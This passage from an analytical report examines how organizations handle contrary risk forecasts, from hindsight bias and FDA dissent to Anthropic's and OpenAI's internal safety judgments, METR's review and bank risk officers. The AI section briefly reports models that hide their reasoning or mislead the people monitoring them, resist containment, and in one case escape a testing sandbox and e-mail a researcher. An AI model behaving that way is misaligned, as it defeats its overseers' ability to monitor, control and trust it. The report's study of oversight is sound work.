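A bad outcome also increases blame. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three invented hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation, and varied only what happened to the patient. On a five-point scale, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 3.25 when the patient died and 2.99 when the patient suffered little or no harm. The difference is small, but the share of participants who chose a punitive recommendation rose from 19% to 29%. Experts in patient safety were less affected overall, but 10 of the 41 chose a punitive recommendation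 after a death, compared with 6 after little or no harm.

### Why most warned projects succeed

Suppose a company ran 1,000 projects and 20 of them failed. Staff had warned about 80% of the projects that failed and 20% of the others.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff gave a warning | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| No warning | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 projects that drew warnings failed, or 7.5%, so a manager who overrides every warning without reading it is right 92.5% of the time. An inquiry that looks only at the 20 failures finds warnings in four out of five and may conclude that management ignores its staff.

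The inquiry cannot tell whether the warnings were useful unless it also looks at projects that succeeded. If the staff had warned about 80% of the successful projects too, the inquiry would still have found a warning in four out of five failures. But 800 projects would then have had a warning, and only 2% of them would have failed, the same rate as for all projects.

The warnings in the table are useful, because a project with a warning is about 15 times as likely to fail as one without. If stopping a project always prevents the loss from failure, stopping after a warning is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 7.5% of that loss.

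Suppose a failure costs $100 million and stopping a project costs $2 million. Stopping all 212 warned projects would cost $424 million, while overriding every warning would lead to 16 failures and cost $1.6 billion. A manager who overrides every warning is right 196 times but costs the company almost $1.2 billion more than one who stops every project. If stopping a project cost $10 million instead, stopping them all would cost $2.12 billion, and the company would do better to override the warnings. The manager is right 196 times in either case, so that record doesn't show whether overriding the warnings was the better policy.

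A manager who acts only when failure is more likely than not would stop none of these projects. The economist Thomas Schelling described this habit in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, writing that people cannot rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", and that by then it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

The manager can often also check the warning before deciding. Suppose an inspection costs $200,000 and reliably identifies the projects that will fail. Inspecting all 212 projects and stopping the 16 bad ones would cost about $74 million, far less than stopping every project or overriding every warning. Real inspections are less reliable, but the same reasoning applies to Zeira's reservists and the pictures of Columbia's wing. Checking would have been worthwhile even if the warnings had turned out to be false.

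### How common is dissent when nothing has gone wrong?

The 20% in the example is invented, but internal disagreement was about as common in one set of drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency has to publish its scientific reviews of each new drug it approves. In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) read the files on all 174 novel drugs approved from 2011 to 2015 and found recorded disagreements about 42 of the drugs, or 24%. In 12 cases, reviewers or managers disagreed about whether to approve the drug.

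If one of these drugs had later harmed many patients, journalists would have had about a one in four chance of finding a disagreement in its file, even if disagreements were unrelated to harm. The study shows how common dissent was, but MacGregor and colleagues did not examine whether the disputed drugs caused more problems later, so we can't tell how often the dissenters were right. The study also leaves out drugs that the agency rejected, where objections may have prevailed.

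In 11 of the 12 disputes over approval, the FDA required further studies or a program to manage the drug's risks. Such conditions are a middle course between stopping a project and ignoring a warning, though the files don't prove that the dissent caused them.

Researchers can look for bad judgment by studying a complete set of decisions instead of starting from disasters. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, describes a study by Carpenter and colleagues of drug approvals after a 1992 law introduced review deadlines. Approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and this was associated with more safety problems once the drugs were on sale. The finding concerns haste rather than suppression, but the same method would work for contrary forecasts.

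### What people learn from a lucky escape

In the example, a manager who overrides ten warnings has a 46% chance of seeing no failure. Managers with that perfect record might reasonably expect colleagues to admire their judgment.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. They rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager whose mission failed differed significantly from both. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of an older experiment, found that people considered outcomes more important in judging a decision when the outcome was good. A lucky manager may therefore get more credit than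 an unlucky one who showed the same judgment.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In a computer exercise, students made daily operating decisions and earned payoffs that depended on the results. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often because the risk felt lower to them, though they did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager could therefore honestly report a 10% chance of failure and still act as if the danger had shrunk.

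It can be reasonable to find near misses reassuring. Sandman pointed out that workers who do not know how often a practice leads to accidents learn something about its safety each time it does no harm. Someone who knows that there is one accident for every fifty near misses should take a rise in near misses as a warning. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were sensibly updating their estimates, but that explanation does not fit well with people taking more risk when the probability was unchanged.

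The way people hear about a near miss also affects how careful they are. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, in an abstract that Schneier reproduced in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), reported that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. According to Sandman, stressing how lucky the escape was only makes people about as careful as those who never heard of the near miss. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) similarly found that people who read about an earlier hurricane near miss that did no damage were more optimistic and less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing.

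These experiments suggest that managers may reject some warnings because they reason poorly, not because they want to suppress them. Managers who have overridden several warnings without harm may sincerely feel safe, and their superiors, who see only the results, may promote them.

### Evidence that could separate suppression from reasoned rejection

Investigators who want to avoid hindsight need four kinds of evidence.

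1. A forecast with a date and a probability from before the outcome. "Concerned about the cold" will look prophetic after a failure and be forgotten after a success, but people can score a 10% forecast either way.
2. The reasons that the decision-maker gave at the time. They should concern the forecast itself and be specific enough for someone else to check. Abrams's cable fails this test because his main worry was what reporters would conclude.
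3. The scrutiny that the same manager gave to welcome estimates. A cautious manager demands good evidence from everyone, while an owner protecting a judgment demands it mostly from people who disagree. NASA, for example, asked more of the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia than it had asked of the case for flying after the October foam loss.
4. The treatment of warnings on projects that went well. Reviewers should judge a mixture of successes and failures without knowing which is which, since telling Fischhoff's students to ignore the outcome made little difference.

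The evidence from companies, intelligence agencies and engineering meets these tests unevenly.

| Case | Forecast from before the outcome | Reasons from the time | Scrutiny of welcome estimates | Comparison with successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ford and Koch markets | Yes, with probabilities | Few | Unknown | Yes |
| Vietnam, 1967 | Yes, as troop numbers | Yes, in cables | Weaker: the ceiling blocked only high totals | No |
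| Israel, 1973 | Yes, mostly in words | Some | Unknown | One earlier false alarm |
| Israel, 2023 | Yes, in words | Yes, but brief | Unknown | No |
| Iraq, 2002 | Yes, in words | Yes | Weaker, according to Pillar | No |
| Challenger | Yes, as a temperature limit | Mostly from later testimony | Weaker: the engineers had to prove danger | Earlier flights only |
| Columbia | No forecast of a loss | Some, in e-mails and notes | Weaker | Earlier foam losses only |
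| Fukushima | Yes, as a wave height | Partly | Unknown | No |

The company markets recorded probabilities in advance and covered successes as well as failures, so hindsight cannot explain why staff forecasts did well there. But the markets provide little evidence about why managers ignored those forecasts. Berg, for example, does not say why someone closed the Microsoft market early.

The intelligence and engineering cases have the opposite weakness. They describe in detail how managers treated particular warnings, but they include almost no probabilities and no count of similar warnings where the feared event didn't happen. So they don't show how often organizations suppress accurate forecasts, or whether the people who give warnings are usually right. A reader who concludes from these disasters that managers should normally defer to worried engineers makes the same mistake as the inquiry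 in the example.

Some findings of suppression, however, do not depend on the outcome. The command in Saigon would have suppressed the higher count even if the Tet offensive had never happened. Scully suppressed Foster's Medicare estimate even though it was probably too high. Managers at Thiokol and Marshall would have been seriously at fault for how they handled the engineers' warning even if Challenger had landed safely.

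Hindsight matters more when the charge is that someone should have known better. The colonel who dismissed the warning about Hamas in 2023 gave a reason, and it is hard to say how unreasonable he was without knowing how many equally alarming reports had been wrong. The Japanese courts that disagreed about TEPCO's executives faced a similar difficulty. The company's long silence toward its regulator is easier to judge, because the judgment does not depend on whether the tsunami was foreseeable.

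## Who owns safety judgments at AI developers, and what has happened to contrary estimates?

Nobody yet knows how most safety judgments at AI developers will turn out. This makes hindsight less of a problem, but it also means nobody can score those judgments for accuracy. Outsiders can examine only who made the estimate, who disagreed and how the company treated the disagreement.

Most of the disagreements described here come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. This may not mean that its staff disagree more than staff elsewhere, since a more secretive developer would leave less to criticize. Anthropic publishes long risk reports, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the one from August 2026 contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose.

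### Who assesses, who decides and who can overrule

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, but in practice the leadership decides what counts as sufficient. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release.

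OpenAI made its board's safety committee independent in September 2024, with Zico Kolter as chair. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release. But it learns about safety evaluations from company leaders, so it may not hear of a contrary forecast if they leave it out of their briefings. NASA had the same weakness in 1986. Before the Challenger launch, the manager of the shuttle program heard about the parachutes but not about the engineers' concerns over the O-rings.

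OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on the committee until that change. His departure made it more independent because he no longer helped oversee his own decisions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists five other employees among the original members, only two of whom still held the same or similar roles by April 2025. The people responsible for a safety judgment may have left before anyone learns whether it was right.

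Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff had to write a report on each new model making an affirmative case that it was well short of the danger thresholds. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then made the final decision. This placed the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was not ready to fly. Staff could also report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, but an engineer who only thought that a risk estimate was too low would have had no breach to report.

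Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus for the company's share sale that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of shares. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Trust, which would gain control only after enough founders had left. The responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is a founder. The founders are therefore responsible for the main safety judgments and very hard to overrule. That could help them suppress a warning, but it could also let them act on one when doing so is expensive and investors object.

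### What the owners stand to lose

A finding that Anthropic's next model is too dangerous to sell would be expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. But Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion, so a short delay would not threaten its survival.

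As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the business plan is for AI to speed up the development of better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Its safety policy treats the same speed-up as a danger above a certain level. This creates a conflict of interest for the people who decide whether Anthropic has reached that level, because they must judge whether the success they promised investors is also a hazard.

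The share sale also created an incentive to put warnings on record, because American investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus. This differs from the earlier worked example, in which a manager is better off if nobody has recorded a warning.

OpenAI's leaders face a similar conflict, since those who can reject a safety recommendation are also responsible for the company's products. The advisers who make the recommendation are themselves company leaders, so they have commercial interests too.

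### The survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic's policy might have required stricter safeguards, called ASL-4. The model did so well on most of the company's tests for this ability that the tests could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

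In the survey, employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Eleven chose it, and five gave answers that implied a higher risk.

Anthropic contacted the five by direct message and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, but "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more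 accurate to report that fifteen people had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one had not answered.

Asking people what they meant by a surprising answer is sensible, but Anthropic asked only those whose answers implied more risk. Suppose six employees misread the question, and as a result three answered too high and three too low. The follow-up would correct only the high answers, so the result would understate the risk even if everyone were honest. An employee may also feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

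The wording may have influenced the answers too. The title mentioned ASL-4, and the introduction told employees that their answers would help to rule it in or out. The crucial question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Software professionals who hear a number before they estimate tend to stay close to it, and employees who read what their company expects may likewise give answers close to that expectation.

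The 50% cut-off was an even larger problem, because fifteen people who all think the chance is 1% would give the same answer as fifteen who all think it is 49%. If the higher options all meant a chance of at least 50%, the average of the 16 original answers could have been anywhere from 16% to 66%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people state any percentage.

METR also doubted that employees can judge such things well. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. This suggests that the answers to Anthropic's survey were weak evidence either way, but not that the survey missed a danger, because the same error would lead staff to overrate a model.

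METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the model was very low. By then the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research, and METR's own tests supported the same conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the participants. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote "Yikes" about the company's reliance on a staff survey, but he thought the release was justified and that every other developer's system was worse.

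Anthropic had reasons for rejecting the five original answers, but its procedure was lopsided. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, disclosed those answers and explained why the company had set them aside, so outsiders could check the reasoning and find the mistake. Questioning a few of the reassuring answers as well would have been fairer and would have taken only a few more messages.

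### A factor just below two

Anthropic had argued in the February report that the model could not fully automate research. METR also objected that AI could speed up progress dramatically without doing so, since humans might still choose the direction of the research while AI ran all the experiments. By the summer, the size of that speed-up had become the main question.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's current policy that the company can cross in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI capabilities to advance in one year as much as they otherwise would in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling in pace, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Expecting the doubling is enough, even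 if Anthropic has not yet observed it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The company also showed METR a private version, whose central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

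The public wording, "less than 2", was true but gave readers little information. Like the team lead's "promising" in the earlier example, it covered a wide range. It would have fit an estimate of 1.1 as well as 1.97, so readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to 2. If the estimate had been as likely to be too low as too high, the true factor would have had a slightly less than even chance of exceeding 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would lower that chance. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

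METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. The evaluators also thought it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. The two organizations therefore disagreed more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves.

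Anthropic's public report gave a softer estimate than its private one. "Suppression" is too strong a word for this, because Anthropic gave METR the private version and allowed it to publish the comparison. But the public had only the softer version from August until November, and the company used the models throughout that period.

The August report also contained an open disagreement, which the people who wanted a higher risk estimate won. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had its own AI, Claude, review the assessment and published the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Claude's statement that the higher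 rating was "genuinely contested" and adds that senior staff argued for and against it. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair and admitted that two of them deserved a fuller answer, but published the report without one.

The same report disclosed that for eleven months Anthropic had not noticed a gap in the filters that should have screened some conversations for help with biological weapons. The official risk estimate was wrong because nobody knew about the gap, and protecting contrary forecasts cannot correct that kind of error.

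### METR's estimate for October 2026

Between August 12 and October 29, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. It published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result. Progress on open-ended work may be slower.

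The public part of the evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. The team also relied on other evidence, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

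METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI by October. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. If the estimate is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

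In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees estimated that the company's best internal model sped up their own work by about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a speedup that large could be consistent with the company progressing only twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and she wrote the essay in her own name.

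Her calculation has two steps. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose that each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units while computing power still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three, so researchers must find them three times as fast. (If methods normally contribute two-thirds of progress, they have to come 2.5 times as fast.)

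The second step concerns the researchers' time. They need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster helps only up to a point. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Finding methods three times as fast then takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allowed for a range of four to nine times as much labor, then raised her estimate to about ten times because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

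That is close to the 12 that employees reported, but both numbers are rough. The employees voted with emoji, and the calculated number depends heavily on how much labor matters compared with experiments. The comparison shows that the staff's estimate is not absurd, but it is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

Some outsiders had expected much less acceleration than Anthropic's staff reported. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz pointed out that people inside the companies had been warning for some time that progress was very fast. If METR's estimate is right, the insiders forecast this better, perhaps because they could see unreleased models.

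Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, and also called the details commercially sensitive. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic withheld the evidence for reasons unrelated to its strength, and did not claim that it was weak. This would have been suppression if Anthropic had also stopped METR from publishing its conclusion. METR did publish, so decision-makers outside the company could learn the estimate, but they could not examine most of the reasons for it.

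### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's position changed over about two weeks. Its first prospectus, on October 26, warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added that this had already happened. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

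| Date in 2026 | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public report | Acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Anthropic, private version | Just below 2, and could plausibly be higher |
| November 2 | Anthropic, amended prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | About twice as fast in October; may have crossed the threshold by July 15 |
| November 9 | Anthropic, document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
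| November 10 | Anthropic, second amended prospectus | Threshold met, judging by expected progress |

The last two statements are compatible because, as Zinner explains, one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not claim to have observed a doubling due to AI.

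METR's finding does not settle whether the doubling had already happened. METR compared Anthropic's progress with its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, which is a harder standard. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in the ordinary sense, but others could accept METR's figure and still disagree with her.

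A company that waits for test scores before deciding may act too late, because the scores reflect research done months earlier. Anthropic acted on a forecast instead, announcing that it expected to cross the line, and so avoided the habit Schelling described of waiting until one is sure. It also accepted a conclusion less favorable than its August report. An owner determined to defend an old estimate would have resisted that conclusion.

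Outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of the redactions. Zinner found the decision in the prospectus, but no announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. This is consistent with Anthropic having made the admission because of its duty to investors, though it had promised to publish more on acceleration soon.

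It isn't clear how much the decision changed. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work at this stage and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." On November 10, Anthropic was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

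This was therefore an open disagreement, and the official forecast moved toward the contrary one. It is unclear whether METR caused that change, because three days before METR published, Anthropic had warned that it might soon meet the threshold.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, the news site Axios reported much broader doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Madison Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that the companies have found these models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or mislead the people monitoring them about it. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training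 new models.

Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

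The report is good evidence that serious doubts exist, but it cannot show how common they are. Its sources were anonymous, it says "many" without giving a figure, and worried people are more likely than others to talk to a journalist. None of the doubts came with a probability or a date, so nobody will be able to score them later.

The employees also did not describe a particular estimate that an executive had refused to hear. Their doubts about release match what the companies have done so far, since neither has released the models. The dispute is instead over whether to use such models internally and whether to train more of them. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded part of the critics' case, telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Next Web notes that one unreleased model covered by Anthropic's August report had not gone through all of the company's pre-release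 tests.

In these cases, unlike most of the earlier ones, leaders often voice the alarming forecast themselves, and those who do could not later claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the whole industry to slow down. The company's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and repeated the point when the company went public. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

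A company can accept a contrary forecast, without suppressing it, and still carry on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that executives put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if every developer continues, 9% if only their company stops and 3% if all of them stop. They may agree completely with their most worried employees about the 10%, yet think that stopping alone would achieve little and that they would lose the company. Every developer can make this argument, and its weak point is the 9%, because each company judges for itself how much its own pause would achieve and has reason to underestimate the effect. Employees who dispute that figure would be challenging the official view much more directly than employees who warn that AI is dangerous.

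### Decisions to hold back

Warnings have sometimes led a developer to delay a release. The Next Web reports that Anthropic withheld its most capable model after the model escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and e-mailed a researcher. This shows the company was willing to give up a release, but it was an easy case for a forecaster because the model had already done something alarming, and nobody had to persuade a manager by citing a probability.

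A delay that no incident prompted would be better evidence that forecasts matter. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, to allow for more security. That delay may qualify, since better security guards against future harm, but an earlier breach could also have prompted it.

The delay also does not show that a contrary forecast changed anyone's mind. To judge that, outsiders would need an estimate, made by staff or management before the delay, of how dangerous it would be to start on time. The spokesperson could have made the same statement if employees had argued for a much longer delay and lost.

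## Which safeguards have worked elsewhere?

Intelligence agencies, banks and NASA have tried for decades to make sure decision-makers hear contrary forecasts. They have appointed people to object, let specialists bypass the project's manager, protected staff who report problems and changed what people are held accountable for. Randomized experiments support some of these ideas, but their participants had no official forecast to defend. The evidence from organizations where managers did have one consists of correlations and individual cases.

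### Assigned and genuine dissent

In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Managers have since borrowed the idea, and ask someone to criticize a plan whatever that person thinks of it. On the June project, the manager might ask a colleague from marketing to argue that the software will be late. The colleague risks little, because everyone knows the manager asked for the objection.

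The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that appointing a devil's advocate works, and describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favored a low award. The messages they read seemed to come from the other three, but the researchers had written them in advance. Some participants saw one person argue for a high award and believed that the person meant it. Others saw the same arguments from someone they thought the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. The rest saw no dissent.

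Participants who thought the dissenter was sincere considered both sides of the case. Those who faced a devil's advocate read the same objections but came up with more arguments for the position they already held.

In the second experiment, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Nemeth compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who openly agreed with the position the experimenter had assigned. Only the sincere dissenter led people to think of more solutions. Nemeth argues that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they cannot change that person's mind.

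The "sincere" dissenters were also following a script, so these experiments measured the effect of believing that an objector is sincere. They counted thoughts and solutions but did not test whether anyone reached a better decision.

Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers, in groups of three, in which real disagreement among members reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. A devil's advocate may still help when members already disagree. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course when their members disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. Stone, Sivitanides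 and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with a method in which someone argues for a rival plan. Across 25 groups, devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer.

A manager who wants a useful objection should therefore look first for someone who already disagrees. The June project has six engineers who do.

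### Israel's devil's advocate unit

After the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence directorate set up a permanent unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit, which Kuperwasser (2007) describes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, was staffed with experienced officers whom the analysts respected. These officers criticized the analysts' reports and wrote papers on drastic changes that nobody expected. Their memos went directly to the directorate's chief and all the major decision-makers, so a skeptical superior could not hold them back, as Siman-Tov's superior had done in 1973.

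Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo criticizing their own department's conclusions, but few did. Kuperwasser suggested that this was because the official assessments may already have included the analysts' opinions. He also wrote that senior officers did not criticize people who used the memos. But he had run the research division until 2006, so the memos would have contradicted his own staff. Analysts may have seen the risk differently.

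The unit struggled to stay influential. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a history of the unit by three writers who had access to internal documents. The history describes friction with the analysts, who could complain that the unit's staff did not know the details. It also finds that the unit was most effective when the directorate's chief trusted its head. This dependence on trust is a weakness in a safeguard, because the chief is responsible for the assessments that the unit criticizes. By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024).

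The unit still gave a warning before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head wrote to senior army and government decision-makers on September 21 and 26, and made the same argument at two meetings. He said Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering.

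The warning reached the right people, but nobody was required to respond to it. Hanauer and Connell write that no senior commander is known to have asked for a skeptical reading of the intelligence on Gaza until the morning of the attack. They doubt that a larger unit would have persuaded anyone. Nemeth's experiments suggest one reason: readers expect a devil's advocate to disagree, so they learn little when one does.

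Readers may also have had a fair reason to discount the warning. A unit that always argues against the official assessment will be right whenever that assessment is wrong. But if it writes 20 such papers a year and only one proves correct, the army cannot mobilize for all 20.

The unit's history proposes judging it by whether it makes analysts defend their assumptions, whatever happens afterward. There is one sign that the analysts were reconsidering in 2023. Amit Saar, the head of the research division, said he had drafted an urgent letter warning that Israel's enemies saw an opportunity to attack. He planned to send it after the holiday on which Hamas struck.

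The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* recommends training all analysts to question assumptions instead of relying on a few official contrarians. Hanauer and Connell suggest that analysts could have war-gamed the captured Hamas plan to test whether it was beyond the group's abilities. This would have given the skeptics better evidence than another memo could.

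### Risk officers at banks

Banks give the job of judging risk to a risk officer who is not responsible for profits. Traders can earn large bonuses from bets that usually make a little money and occasionally lose a lot. The risk officer can object to such bets, but needs enough standing to win the argument.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets. They used annual reports and other filings to score each company's risk management on whether one officer was responsible for risk across the company, how important that officer was, and how well the board oversaw risk.

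They then compared the scores with tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days).

Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits relative to their assets during the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each company with itself over time from 1995 to 2010, and found that a higher score was associated with lower tail risk the following year.

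The risk officers may not have caused all of this, because cautious executives may both take fewer risks and hire strong risk officers. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The companies with the highest tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it more than others. Comparing a company with itself over time rules out lasting differences in culture, but an executive who has had a scare might cut risk and promote the risk officer in the same year. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that such changes could not explain the whole pattern, though they found it very difficult to separate the effect of risk officers from that of executives' caution.

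A bank may also appoint a risk manager just to satisfy the authorities and leave the real power with the traders, a possibility that Ellul and Yerramilli considered. Investors give executives little reason to strengthen risk management, since companies where it was stronger had higher share returns during the crisis but not in ordinary years.

### NASA after Columbia

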